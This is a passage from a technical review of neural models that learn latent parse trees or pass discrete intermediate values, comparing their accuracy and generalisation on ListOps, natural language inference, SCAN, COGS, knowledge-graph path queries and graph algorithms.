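Its accuracy was 99.97%, and *Ordered Memory Baselines* (2023) later obtained 99.93% in a replication. Keeping only the largest weight at each step gives a tree, and on ListOps these trees had an F1 of 100 against the gold trees. Agreement between runs also depends on the task. On a synthetic logic task, the same model's trees had an average F1 of 84.3 against the reference, with a spread of 14.4, while accuracy barely changed from run to run. Different runs had grouped consecutive operations in different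 but equally valid ways.

Two years before their paper on Beam Tree cells, Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, relaxed the tree more directly. Their model, CRvNN, gives each position i two numbers between 0 and 1. The composition probability c_i is the degree to which the vector at i should merge into its right-hand neighbour, and the existential probability e_i is the degree to which the position still counts. Writing l for the left-hand neighbour of i, one round of updates is

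r_i ← c_l · f(r_l, r_i) + (1 − c_l) · r_i

e_i ← e_i · (1 − c_i)

If every c is 0 or 1, the model builds an ordinary tree. If c is 0.9 for "[MIN", the position of the 4 afterwards holds a weighted average of 90% "[MIN 4" and 10% plain 4, and "[MIN" keeps a weight of 0.1. The neighbours also become weighted averages, because positions can now partly exist. Every step has a useful gradient, so backpropagation works without estimators for discrete choices.

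The relaxation needs a constraint to keep it close to a tree. If two neighbouring positions merge to the right at the same time, one vector moves into a position that is itself disappearing. Chowdhury and Caragea make neighbours compete, with u for the raw scores and r for the right-hand neighbour:

c_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_l) + exp(u_r) + 1)

CRvNN reached 99.6% on average over five runs. Without the competition, the average was 90.8%, with a spread of 16 points.

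The cell mattered at least as much as the tree. CRvNN uses the gated recursive cell from *Ordered Memory*. When Chowdhury and Caragea replaced it with an LSTM-type cell, accuracy fell to 71.2%, and when they kept the cell but merged strictly from left to right, accuracy fell to 83.4%. *Ordered Memory* fell to 63.1% with a simpler cell. Because RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel used LSTM-type cells, their low scores relative to CRvNN and *Ordered Memory* cannot be attributed to the parser alone. Havrylov and colleagues succeeded with an LSTM-type cell, so the gated recursive cell was not strictly necessary.

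### Keeping several candidate trees

ST-Gumbel commits to one merge at a time and cannot undo it. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) address this with a beam search that keeps several candidate trees, usually five. At each step, the model extends every candidate with each of its five best merges, which gives 25 candidates, and keeps the five with the highest total log-probability. A merge that scored well at first can therefore still be dropped if the merges that follow it score worse than the alternatives. At the end, the model averages the five final vectors, weighted by their scores.

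In the plain version, the discarded candidates receive no gradient, so training cannot correct the parser for discarding a good one. A variant called OneSoft keeps the four best candidates unchanged and fills the fifth place with a weighted average of the other 21, so every candidate receives a gradient. At test time the model returns to the plain selection, so each of the five candidates follows a definite tree and they are blended only in the final average.

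### Longer expressions

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained all their main models with the gated recursive cell on the original ListOps data, after removing expressions longer than 100 symbols. This left about 75,000 examples, with at most five arguments per operator. Their figures are median percentages from three runs. The figures for random trees come from a control experiment in the same paper.

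| Model | Tree | Original test set | Length 900–1,000 | 10 arguments | 15 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-tree model | supplied | 99.95 | 100 | 80.5 | 79 |
| CRvNN | relaxed | 99.82 | 98 | 65.45 | 45.1 |
| Beam Tree with OneSoft | five candidates, partly relaxed in training | 99.92 | 97.2 | 76.05 | 67.9 |
| Plain Beam Tree | five candidates | 99.39 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 63.7 |
| Ordered Memory | relaxed | 99.88 | 76.9 | 84.15 | 75.05 |
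| Greedy Gumbel tree | one hard tree | 74.89 | 37.9 | 51.35 | 50.5 |
| Random trees | random | 70.56 | 37.53 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Recurrent network | left to right | 84.05 | 15.1 | 37.35 | 30.1 |

The table covers the strongest tree models of 2023 but not the continuous networks that have since done well on ListOps. On the original test set, the top five models score within a point of one another. On expressions ten times as long as those in training, the same cell scores 100% with gold trees and 15.1% when it reads from left to right, which is strong evidence that the order of merging matters. The greedy Gumbel tree does no better than random trees, so any structure it learned did not help on long expressions.

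The best model without gold trees is CRvNN, which never makes a hard choice. A network can therefore get the benefit of tree structure on long inputs without discrete latent variables, which counts against the claim that discreteness itself produces the generalisation. However, CRvNN may end up close to discrete, because its probabilities can move towards 0 and 1 during training. If they all reached 0 or 1, the model would be following a definite tree.

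The table does not show that relaxed trees are better than hard ones. CRvNN's median accuracy is 0.8 points higher than that of Beam Tree with OneSoft, and their means over the three runs are 94.9% and 92.2%, with spreads of 4.9 and 8.6 points. Ordered Memory is also fully relaxed, but its accuracy falls to 76.9%. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that its soft updates let small errors build up over long inputs, a weakness that hard choices should avoid. When they relaxed the beam selection completely, using a differentiable sorting method, accuracy at this length fell to 29.4%. The comparison does not include the parser of Havrylov and colleagues, the most successful one with purely hard choices.

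The ranking also changed with the training data. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained the models again on 100,000 newly generated expressions with nesting up to depth 6. At lengths of 900 to 1,000, plain Beam Tree had a median of 99.9%, ahead of CRvNN at 98.9% and OneSoft at 97.1%. They credit the larger training set, but the new expressions also had a lower nesting limit, so the cause is uncertain. Ordered Memory's median rose to 96.4%, but its results varied widely between runs. Over ten runs it averaged 61.9% with a spread of 29 points, while plain Beam Tree averaged 97.9% with a spread of 4.

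Relaxation clearly helps the parser learn. With two candidates instead of five, plain Beam Tree scored 50.2% on the longest expressions of the original comparison and OneSoft scored 91%. Both select candidates in the same hard way at test time, so the 41-point difference must come from training. Keeping several trees is not enough by itself. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea ran five greedy Gumbel trees side by side and averaged the results, accuracy was 25.1%, lower than for a single tree.

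All of these models need a lot of time or memory. On 100 expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, the recurrent network took 1.3 minutes and 0.03 GB of memory, plain Beam Tree took 5.1 minutes and 27 GB, and CRvNN took 8 minutes and 43 GB when it could not stop early. Ordered Memory needed only 0.35 GB but took 38 minutes. A model that computes a soft combination of all possible trees ran out of memory at 500 symbols.

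Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also caution that an extracted tree shows the order in which the model merged its vectors, which may differ from the order in which it worked out the results. The cell can override the parser's order, since even a network that merges strictly from left to right can keep items apart inside its vectors and combine them later.

### More arguments

Every model in the comparison was less accurate on longer lists. With 15 arguments per operator, even the gold-tree model fell to 79%. Its trees were correct, so the errors must come from the cell, which had never combined more than five items in one list. MED is a likely source of errors because the cell may have to keep track of how often each digit has occurred to find a median. MAX, MIN and SM need only a running result with ten possible values, however long the list is. There are 2,002 possible collections of five digits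 and about 1.3 million of fifteen, nearly all of them unlike anything in training.

The models also rank differently on number of arguments than on length. CRvNN, the best model without gold trees on long expressions, scored 45.1% with 15 arguments, ten points below random trees. Ordered Memory was the best of the models that infer their own trees, and with ten arguments it beat the gold-tree model by almost four points. Better parsing cannot explain that lead, since the other model had the correct trees, and both models use the same cell. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea think the stack may suit long lists better, but they did not test this.

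The newer training set made little difference here, as the gold-tree model scored 77.1% with 15 arguments. That model already had the correct trees, so a better parser would not solve the problem. Any improvement would have to come from changing how the model computes and passes on its values.

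## Learned parse trees on natural language

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) found that latent-tree models can classify English well with trees that follow no recognisable grammar. They retrained ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, which later failed on ListOps, to do natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each model follows a tree to merge a sentence's words into one vector, and a classifier compares the two sentences' vectors. The researchers ran each model five times, training on just under a million sentence pairs from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI.

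The closest comparison for ST-Gumbel is SPINN-NC, which merges vectors in the same way but learns to parse from the output of the conventional Stanford Parser. Williams and colleagues supplied another model with its trees directly, using Stanford parses, random trees, or balanced trees, which are as shallow as possible. In the table, accuracy is the best run's percentage correct on the MultiNLI test set, agreement is an F1 score, and depth is the average number of merges between a word and the final vector.

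| Model | Source of trees | Accuracy | Agreement between runs | Agreement with Stanford parses | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | learned from the task | 69.5 | 49.9 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | learned from the task | 67.3 | 92.7 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| SPINN-NC | learned from Stanford parses | 68.1 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 6.1 |
| Supplied trees | Stanford parses | 68.2 | – | – | 5.7 |
| Supplied trees | balanced | 68.2 | 100 | 21.3 | 3.9 |
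| Supplied trees | random | 68.0 | 32.6 | 27.0 | 4.4 |
| LSTM | none | 69.1 | – | – | – |

Of the two latent-tree models, only ST-Gumbel beats the models that use conventional parses. The LSTM, which uses no tree, also beats them and trails ST-Gumbel by only 0.4 points. ST-Gumbel's lead over SPINN-NC on MultiNLI also depends on a small recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions before the model merges words into a tree, so each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours. Without that network, ST-Gumbel scored 67.5% on MultiNLI and SPINN-NC 67.8%, although ST-Gumbel stayed ahead on SNLI.

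Different runs of RL-SPINN produce almost identical trees because they nearly always join the next word to everything before it, so a reader learns nothing about a sentence from its tree. ST-Gumbel's trees vary with the sentence, but they also vary between runs, and they match the Stanford parses less well than random trees do. ST-Gumbel merged the first two words in 77% of sentences, compared with 50% for random trees, and this produced units like "Kings frequently". Its most sensible pattern was to join a negation to the next word, but this also produced "not at" from "not at all".

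This makes the learned trees hard to use as explanations. In a sentence about people who briefly discussed "the Nazi angle", ST-Gumbel grouped "we briefly" and "discussed the". Williams and colleagues point out that if these groups were units of meaning, the sentence would be about those of us who are brief. The order in which the model merged its vectors doesn't match how the sentence's meaning is put together, and another run with about the same accuracy would have merged them in a different order.

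### Trees that ignore the sentence

If random trees do about as well as parses, the benefit of a tree may have little to do with syntax. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested this on ten tasks in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*. They kept the rest of the network fixed and compared parsed trees and latent trees with three trivial kinds: balanced, left-branching (merging from the start of the sentence) and right-branching (merging from the end). The table shows four of the tasks, averaged over five runs. The first two columns are accuracies, and the last two are BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a reference text (character overlap for the Chinese translations). All the tree models in the table include a recurrent network that reads the sentence first.

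| Encoder | Relation between two words | Inference | English–Chinese translation | Reproducing the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent trees (Gumbel) | 69.2 | 82.9 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Parsed trees | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

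The choice of tree hardly matters for natural language inference. It matters a great deal for reproducing the input, but the best tree for that task ignores the sentence's structure. Shi and colleagues explain this by how many merges separate each word from the final vector. The decoder writes from left to right, so a mistake in the first words makes the rest of the output worse, and a right-branching tree keeps those words closest to the final vector. A balanced tree keeps every word fairly close. In a sentence of 34 words, the average for the translation data, no word in a balanced tree passes through more than six merges, whereas the first word in a left-branching tree passes through 33.

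To test this, they generated random trees of varying depth for three tasks, and shallower trees generally did better. This also fits ST-Gumbel's preference for shallow trees, which Williams and colleagues had suspected made the merging function easier to learn. So the structure mattered for some of these tasks because it shortened paths, not because it grouped words correctly. A continuous network can shorten paths without a tree by using self-attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. When Shi and colleagues added self-attention to the LSTM, it reached 72.5% on word relations, matching the best tree model. However, its score on reproducing the input fell to 60.4, so self-attention did not replace the tree on every task.

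They suggest that recurrent encoders may already learn syntax implicitly, and do not conclude that parses are useless. Their test sentences also resemble the training sentences, and a correct tree might help more when the test requires new combinations.

### Familiar words in new combinations

In SCAN, a benchmark Lake and Baroni published in 2018, models translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice after walk" into WALK JUMP JUMP. In one split, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the test data combine it with other words. Another split leaves the phrase "around right" out of the training data. A third has training outputs of up to 22 actions and test outputs of 24 to 48.

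In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a model must translate English sentences into their logical forms. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) gives examples of the two kinds of test in COGS. In a lexical test, a word that was always a subject in training, such as "hedgehog", appears as an object. In a structural test, phrases like "the cake on the plate", which were always objects in training, appear as subjects. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that Kim and Linzen's Transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the new combinations.

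### A parser that assembles programs

Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, built a latent-tree model that translates sentences into programs. A network predicts whether each stretch of words is a constant (such as the state of New York), a "join" of two smaller parts, or words that add no meaning. A search finds a high-scoring tree, and fixed rules turn it into a program. If one part names a state and the other is a relation that takes a state, the join applies the relation to the state. The values passed up the tree are pieces of program, so both the values and the structure are discrete.

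The training data contain the correct program but no tree. The parser searches for the tree it scores highest among those that produce the correct program, then trains on that tree as if it were the annotated answer. The program provides much more feedback than the single digit given for each ListOps expression, because it contains every constant and specifies how they nest.

GeoQuery is a set of 880 questions about US geography. The closest continuous baseline uses the same pretrained encoder, BERT, but generates the program one symbol at a time, without a tree. BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, doesn't use a tree either.

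| Test (accuracy, %) | Span-based parser | Same, without hand-written lexicon | BERT baseline | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "right" | 100 | 100 | 77.7 | 50.5 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 100 | 100 | 95.3 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, random split | 86.1 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 |
| GeoQuery, new program templates | 82.2 | 65.9 | 49.6 | 67.0 |
| GeoQuery, longer programs | 63.6 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 19.3 |

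The parser's advantage appears only when the test requires new combinations, as we would expect if explicit composition were the cause. But Herzig and Berant also gave the parser rules for combining parts, a type system that defines which combinations are legal, and a lexicon with up to two example phrases for each constant. The lexicon accounts for half of the parser's 33-point lead over the BERT baseline on new templates, and without it the parser falls just behind BART. On longer programs, the parser still leads the BERT baseline by 15 points without the lexicon, so the lexicon explains only part of the advantage.

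Learning the trees lost little accuracy compared with training on gold trees, which gave 81.8% on new templates and 68.6% on longer programs. However, one of the parser's built-in assumptions, that each constant matches one phrase, fails for a question about the "minimum, and maximum age" of singers, because the program needs "age" twice and the sentence contains it once.

### A grammar learned from both sides

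*Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (Kim, 2021) describes a model that infers a tree for the input and builds a second tree for the output, in which each node must correspond to a node of the input tree. To translate "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", a rule can expand the node for the whole phrase into two output nodes that both correspond to "jump", and each of these produces JUMP. A neural network computes the probability of each rule from vectors for the output symbol and the input node, so a rule learned for "walk twice" can also apply to "jump twice" if the network gives the two phrases similar vectors.

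Training sums exactly over all output trees and samples the input tree with REINFORCE. The baseline is the score of the parser's most probable tree, much as in the method Havrylov and colleagues used on ListOps. The figures for the other models come from earlier papers.

| SCAN accuracy, % | New uses of "jump" | "Around right" | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent grammar | 96.8 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
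| Recurrent network | 1.7 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| T5-base, a pretrained Transformer | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 |

Kim also built in a constraint. The children of an output node may correspond only to the parent's input node or to something beneath it, which makes the output tree roughly follow the input tree. He calls such restrictions crucial to the results. (He also had to rewrite the lone training example "jump" as "jump jump", because his grammar cannot produce an output of one symbol.)

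The tree was useful for finding mistakes. Kim noticed that the model sometimes translated "x and y" as if it were "x x". Forbidding the split that produced this error raised accuracy by one or two points, and few continuous models can be corrected so directly.

The results on natural text were mixed. The grammar beat a comparable sequence model at rewriting sentences with few training examples, though its output was often ungrammatical. On a small English–French translation set, it scored 23.5 BLEU, against 30.4 for a well-tuned Transformer. Both models correctly translated all eight test sentences that used an invented word, "daxy", in new contexts. The grammar sometimes produced a correct translation from a linguistically wrong input tree, because the output tree could be unconventional in a matching way.

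One variant nearly isolates what made the grammar generalise. When Kim let a recurrent network read the whole sentence before the grammar used it, translation improved to 26.8 BLEU, but accuracy on the "daxy" sentences fell to 75%, and the model also did poorly on SCAN's compositional splits. The trees were still discrete, but the vector for a phrase now contained information about words outside it. A discrete tree therefore isn't enough if the vectors at its nodes can carry information about the rest of the sentence. Herzig and Berant's parser did well on SCAN despite reading the whole sentence with BERT, perhaps because it combines phrases using fixed rules rather than those vectors.

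### Has pretraining closed the gap?

Pretrained language models generalise well on some tests and poorly on others. Moisio and colleagues report that Jabbar and co-authors (2025) found these models had no trouble with the COGS test that moves "the cake on the plate" into subject position. The models' training text included this structure, though not the COGS sentences, so the combination was not new to them. On SCAN, T5-base scores near-perfectly on "jump" but only 14.4% on longer outputs. T5-base and BART are old and small by the standards of 2026, so their failures do not show what current models would do.

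More varied training data can also close part of the gap without a new architecture. Moisio and colleagues added more kinds of noun phrase to COGS and found that a Transformer did better on the structural test. In over a hundred variants of SCAN, variety helped structural generalisation as much as lexical generalisation. Moisio and colleagues argue that Transformers looked bad at structure because the original datasets contained many words but few kinds of phrase.

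Wei (2026) takes the opposite view in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*. On tests that require structural transfer, he cites scores of 40.6% for Transformers and 70.8% for systems with built-in linguistic knowledge. He argues from complexity theory that a pure Transformer cannot learn to evaluate nested expressions of every depth, assuming that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, as most theorists believe. The argument concerns unlimited depth, so a Transformer could still pass a benchmark that ends at depth 12. Wei is equally critical of the systems with built-in knowledge, which he says score well because their designers supply the rules for computing meanings. Herzig and Berant's parser also relies on rules supplied by its designers.

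Newer models are still often given the structure they use. The model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reaches 99.59% on SCAN, but it receives a specification of the grammar. Transformers trained on SCAN still fail on longer outputs and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that many near-perfect methods need extra generated data or architectures that nobody has shown to scale beyond these benchmarks.

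Latent syntax is rare in large language models partly because of its computational demands. The training time of Kim's model grows with the cube of the input length times the cube of the output length, and on realistic translation data he ran out of memory on single examples. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) attributes the field's move away from latent syntax to such scaling limits, and proposes bringing back grammar symbols as discrete latent variables inside a Transformer. Researchers still build smaller models for parsing itself. The model in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) produces a tree for each sentence but no grammar that a person could read. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) keeps an explicit grammar with reusable symbols and rule probabilities, which gives a reader more to inspect than a separate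 tree for each sentence.

### One correct tree or many

On the original ListOps test set, replacing gold trees with random ones lowered the accuracy of Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's model by 29 points. On MultiNLI, replacing Stanford parses with random trees lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The cells and training data differ, but a gap that large mostly reflects how much the answer depends on how the tree groups the input. In ListOps, attaching a number to the wrong operator often changes the result. In natural language inference, a model can often find the right label from the words alone, so training does little to make the parser group them correctly.

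Tasks that output programs or action sequences are closer to ListOps, because the output shows much of the structure. Herzig and Berant's parser recovered the gold trees perfectly on SCAN. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple scenes, its F1 against the gold trees was only 70.6, although 96.7% of its answers were right. They inspected the mismatches and found that the parser's trees were also correct. In "matte block?", the question mark can attach to "block" or to "matte block" without changing the program. A low match with a reference tree is therefore a serious failure on ListOps but may be harmless on CLEVR. Alternative correct trees can't explain ST-Gumbel's grouping of "discussed the", which is not a unit in any standard analysis of English.

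Even real ambiguity may not affect the label. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two parses: either the man has the telescope or the speaker looks through it. Both imply "I saw a man", so a model cannot learn from that training pair which parse to choose. It could learn this from a pair whose second sentence is "The man had a telescope", because only one parse implies it.

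## Discrete values for intermediate results

A model with the correct tree still has to pass a value from each node to the next, and most of the tree models described so far passed on real-valued vectors. A model can instead turn the result of each step into a symbol. In [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], the network computes a vector for the inner list, a classifier scores that vector against the ten digits, and the network passes on the stored vector for the highest-scoring digit, 4. The MAX step then receives the same input as if the expression contained a plain 4, without any small error from the computed vector.

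### Why rounding matters over many steps

Suppose a network represents each digit by a single number, and every step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, the standard deviation is 1.0, and the result rounds to the right digit only 38% of the time. If the network rounds after every step, a step goes wrong only when its own error exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million steps.

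Real classifiers make more mistakes than that, and rounding can't correct a step that produces the wrong symbol. If this happens in 0.1% of steps, about 90% of 100-step computations (0.999¹⁰⁰) are error-free, but only 37% of 1,000-step computations are. Every operation counts as a step, so the number of steps can be much larger than the depth.

Rounding helps only if the errors are small compared with the gap between symbols. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the same example, the network would round to the wrong digit in about a third of all steps. A continuous network may also not need rounding, because its steps may shrink earlier errors. If each step multiplies existing errors by 0.9, the total error can never exceed ten times the largest error introduced at any one step, whereas with a factor of 1.1, an early error grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. A continuous network could learn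 steps that shrink errors, so experiments are needed to find out whether it accumulates them.

Rounding loses information when the network picks the wrong symbol. A vector halfway between 4 and 5 keeps both digits as possibilities, but if the network rounds it to the wrong one, later steps can recover the right digit only by going back to the input.

### ListOps with a digit at every node

Friede and Niepert tested rounding the state of every symbol in their graph network, including operators, to a digit between rounds. A MAX node therefore holds a digit after the first round, and the network must reread the original symbol to determine which operation to apply.

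Ten symbols are enough here because all the arguments of a list reach its operator in the same round. The tree models that merge one neighbour at a time would need more, because after "[MAX 2 9" they have to store the operator as well as the 9. So the designer of a discrete bottleneck has to know what information the later steps will need.

The training set has 20,000 expressions at each depth from 1 to 5, and the tests go up to depth 10. All expressions have at most 50 symbols, so the deeper ones test depth rather than length. The table gives percentages averaged over eight runs, and τ is the Gumbel-softmax temperature.

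| Values passed on | Graph | Answers, depth 1–5 | Links correct | Intermediate accuracy | Answers, depth 8 | Answers, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 91.5 | – | – | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| Continuous | inferred | 96.8 | 77.4 | – | 84.3 | 75.4 |
| Digits, τ = 1 | inferred | 96.1 | 82.3 | 70.9 | 92.6 | 86.9 |
| Digits, τ = 2 | inferred | 96.3 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Continuous | supplied | 98.7 | 100 | – | 86.4 | 71.0 |
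| Digits | supplied | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The model with a discrete graph and continuous values beat the LSTM by five points at the depths it trained on. At depth 10 it scored 75.4% against the LSTM's 76.9%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs, so the discrete graph alone did not improve depth generalisation. Adding discrete values raised accuracy at depth 10 by 11 to 13 points.

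Supplying the correct graph rules out bad parsing as the cause. With continuous values, the correct graph improves accuracy at the training depths, but accuracy at depth 10 is 71.0%, lower than with the inferred graph. With digits, accuracy stays at 99.9%.

The update rule may also exaggerate the gap between the two models, which already differ in what they re-read and how they encode results. The network adds each round's messages to a node's current state, and the published equations include no step that rescales the state. At depth 10, a continuous state therefore accumulates messages over ten rounds, twice the maximum in training, while the discrete model starts again from a clean digit vector each time. A continuous model with a better update rule might extrapolate too. The gold-tree model of Ray Chowdhury and Caragea passes on continuous vectors, and it did extrapolate to expressions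 ten times as long as those in training.

Friede and Niepert did not give the network labels for intermediate results. The digits have the right meanings because intermediate results use the same encoding as the final answers. The depth-1 expressions probably help too, since each shows the network a single operation and its result.

When the model has to infer the graph, almost three in ten intermediate digits are wrong at τ = 1. Intermediate accuracy is 99.9% with the correct graph, so most of these errors must come from wrong links. At τ = 2, intermediate accuracy is eight percentage points lower, but the model extrapolates at least as well, so more accurate intermediate values did not lead to better answers.

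### Following paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a film, the relation "directed by" and a person. A path query gives a starting point and a series of relations. For example, a query can start from a film and follow "directed by" and then "born in" to reach the director's birthplace, without naming the director.

Friede and Niepert make the director a discrete latent variable. ComplEx, a standard scoring function, scores every entity in the graph as a possible result of the first relation. The model selects one entity, takes its stored vector, and applies the second relation to it. The variable has one category per entity, and the discrete step adds no parameters.

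They compared this model with CoKE, a Transformer that reads the whole path, on queries drawn from two collections of facts, WordNet and Freebase. The next table shows the percentage of queries for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. The test queries are the same in every row, but the longest path in training gets shorter from one row to the next.

| Longest training path | WordNet, CoKE | WordNet, discrete | Freebase, CoKE | Freebase, discrete |
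|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 relations | 67.9 | 64.3 | 77.7 | 68.7 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 52.2 | 37.3 | 63.9 |

These are corrected figures. Friede and Niepert explain in a footnote that they revised both sets of results because the original evaluation protocol was flawed. CoKE is ahead when both models train on paths of every length, by nine points on Freebase. On Freebase it also leads on a second measure, the share of wrong candidates that rank below the right answer, except when training includes only single facts. Friede and Niepert still claim to beat the state of the art on several benchmarks, but they no longer beat CoKE on path queries with full training data.

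The discrete model's score drops much less than CoKE's when the training paths are short. After training on single facts, it still answers 63.9% of the Freebase queries, because it follows a longer path by repeating the same step. However, CoKE is not a close continuous counterpart. It is a Transformer, and after training only on single relations it has never processed a sequence of several, which could explain its large drop in the last row regardless of its continuous values.

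An experiment in the appendix makes a much better matched comparison. Friede and Niepert trained the same ComplEx model with and without the discrete step on paths of up to five relations from FB15K-237, another Freebase collection. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in per cent, so a correct answer ranked first counts 100, one ranked second counts 50, one ranked third counts 33, and so on.

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
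|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, trained on single facts | 32.9 | 30.6 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Continuous, trained on all paths | 31.3 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| Discrete | 26.8 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

The performance of the continuous model trained on all paths is steady up to five relations, the longest it saw in training, and then declines quickly. The discrete model's performance does not decline. The continuous model's decline is what we would expect if its errors accumulate.

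The discrete model's score holds up better on longer paths than it would if every step had some chance of ruining the answer. This is probably because different entities often lead to the same answer. For example, picking the wrong actor from a film's cast may still lead to the right country. The score for a path therefore doesn't show how many of its intermediate entities were right.

The discrete model does worst on single facts, where both continuous models beat it. Friede and Niepert say scores jump between one relation and two because the single facts all come from the test portion of the graph, whereas longer paths draw on the full graph, including facts from training. The high scores on long paths therefore mostly measure how well the model chains facts it has already seen, rather than how well it predicts new ones.

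### Labelling every step

The networks with the best results on large inputs also receive labels for the intermediate steps. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on arithmetic problems. Each problem gives values to some variables and defines the others by addition, subtraction or multiplication, with all results taken modulo 23. For example, if one variable is 6 and another is 14, their product is 84, which becomes 15. The training problems have up to 32 variables and the test problems up to 128.

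A problem counts as solved only if every variable is right. A model with 99% accuracy per variable and independent errors would therefore solve only 72% of problems with 32 variables and 28% of those with 128.

The main model applies the same Transformer block repeatedly, and each pass should compute the variables that depend only on variables already known. Altabaa and colleagues compared several versions of the model with conventional Transformers.

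- Transformers trained only on the final values failed beyond small problems, even within the training range.
- Transformers trained to write out a *chain of thought*, a worked solution with one variable after another, were nearly perfect up to 32 variables and did well up to about 40. Beyond that, accuracy dropped quickly.
- The repeated block with continuous states and a label for every step went further than the chain of thought, but its accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew.
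- With the same labels and a discrete state after each pass, accuracy on large problems was significantly better.
- Adding training in self-correction brought accuracy close to perfect at every size tested.

The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth versions, because both receive the same labels. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the gap between them to noise that builds up in the continuous vectors. The gap is consistent with that explanation but does not show what went wrong inside the vectors.

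Altabaa and colleagues built much of the solution in by hand. They split each symbol's state into four parts, for its grammatical role, variable name, operation and numerical value, and fixed the possible entries for each part in advance. At pass t, the training loss covers every variable that should be computable within t passes, so the labels also specify the order of the computation. The number of passes grows with the depth of the problem. The researchers also chose each method's best configuration by its average score over all test sizes, including the large ones, so the results are somewhat optimistic for all methods.

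Discrete states also make these labels easier to use. Because the correct state after each pass is a known list of symbols, the trainer can start every pass from the correct state, whatever the model produced in the pass before. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the model learn each step of a long computation separately. The gradient then doesn't have to pass back through a chain of discrete choices, which is the problem that Friede and Niepert's training remedies address. A continuous model has no single correct vector to start from. Besides removing noise at test time, discrete values may therefore help by making training easier.

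Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, applied the same approach to textbook graph algorithms. They trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 1,600. Their model was right on every test graph for all six tasks, including breadth-first search (visiting nodes in order of distance from a start) and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. With continuous models, errors can add up over a large graph. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, a pointer graph network, one of the continuous baselines, gave the correct output for about 98.5% of nodes but did not get any graph entirely right.

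The network keeps each node and link in one of a few states, corresponding to the states of the algorithm. At each step, a node receives information from exactly one neighbour, whereas ordinary attention averages over several. Without this restriction, attention would spread more thinly as graphs grow.

Finding shortest paths also involves real-valued distances, which a small set of states cannot hold. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova store these numbers separately. The numbers can influence which neighbour a node receives information from, and the network can keep a number, increase it by one, or send it along a link to be added to another. The network learns only when to add, and ordinary arithmetic carries out the addition exactly.

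To find out what discreteness contributed, they removed the discrete states and kept the rest of the design. Performance fell to the level of the baselines or below on every task. The paper gives no figures for this test, but this result and that of Altabaa and colleagues are together good evidence that labels for every step alone do not explain the generalisation.

| Discrete model | Symbols | Labels for intermediate steps | Number of steps | Largest training input | Largest test input |
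|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friede and Niepert, ListOps | ten digits | none | set by depth | depth 5 | depth 10 |
| Friede and Niepert, FB15K-237 | entities in the graph | none | set by path | 5 relations | 10 relations |
| Altabaa and colleagues | four hand-defined parts | every pass | grows with depth | 32 variables | 128 variables |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | states of the algorithm | every step | copied from the algorithm | 16 nodes | 1,600 nodes |

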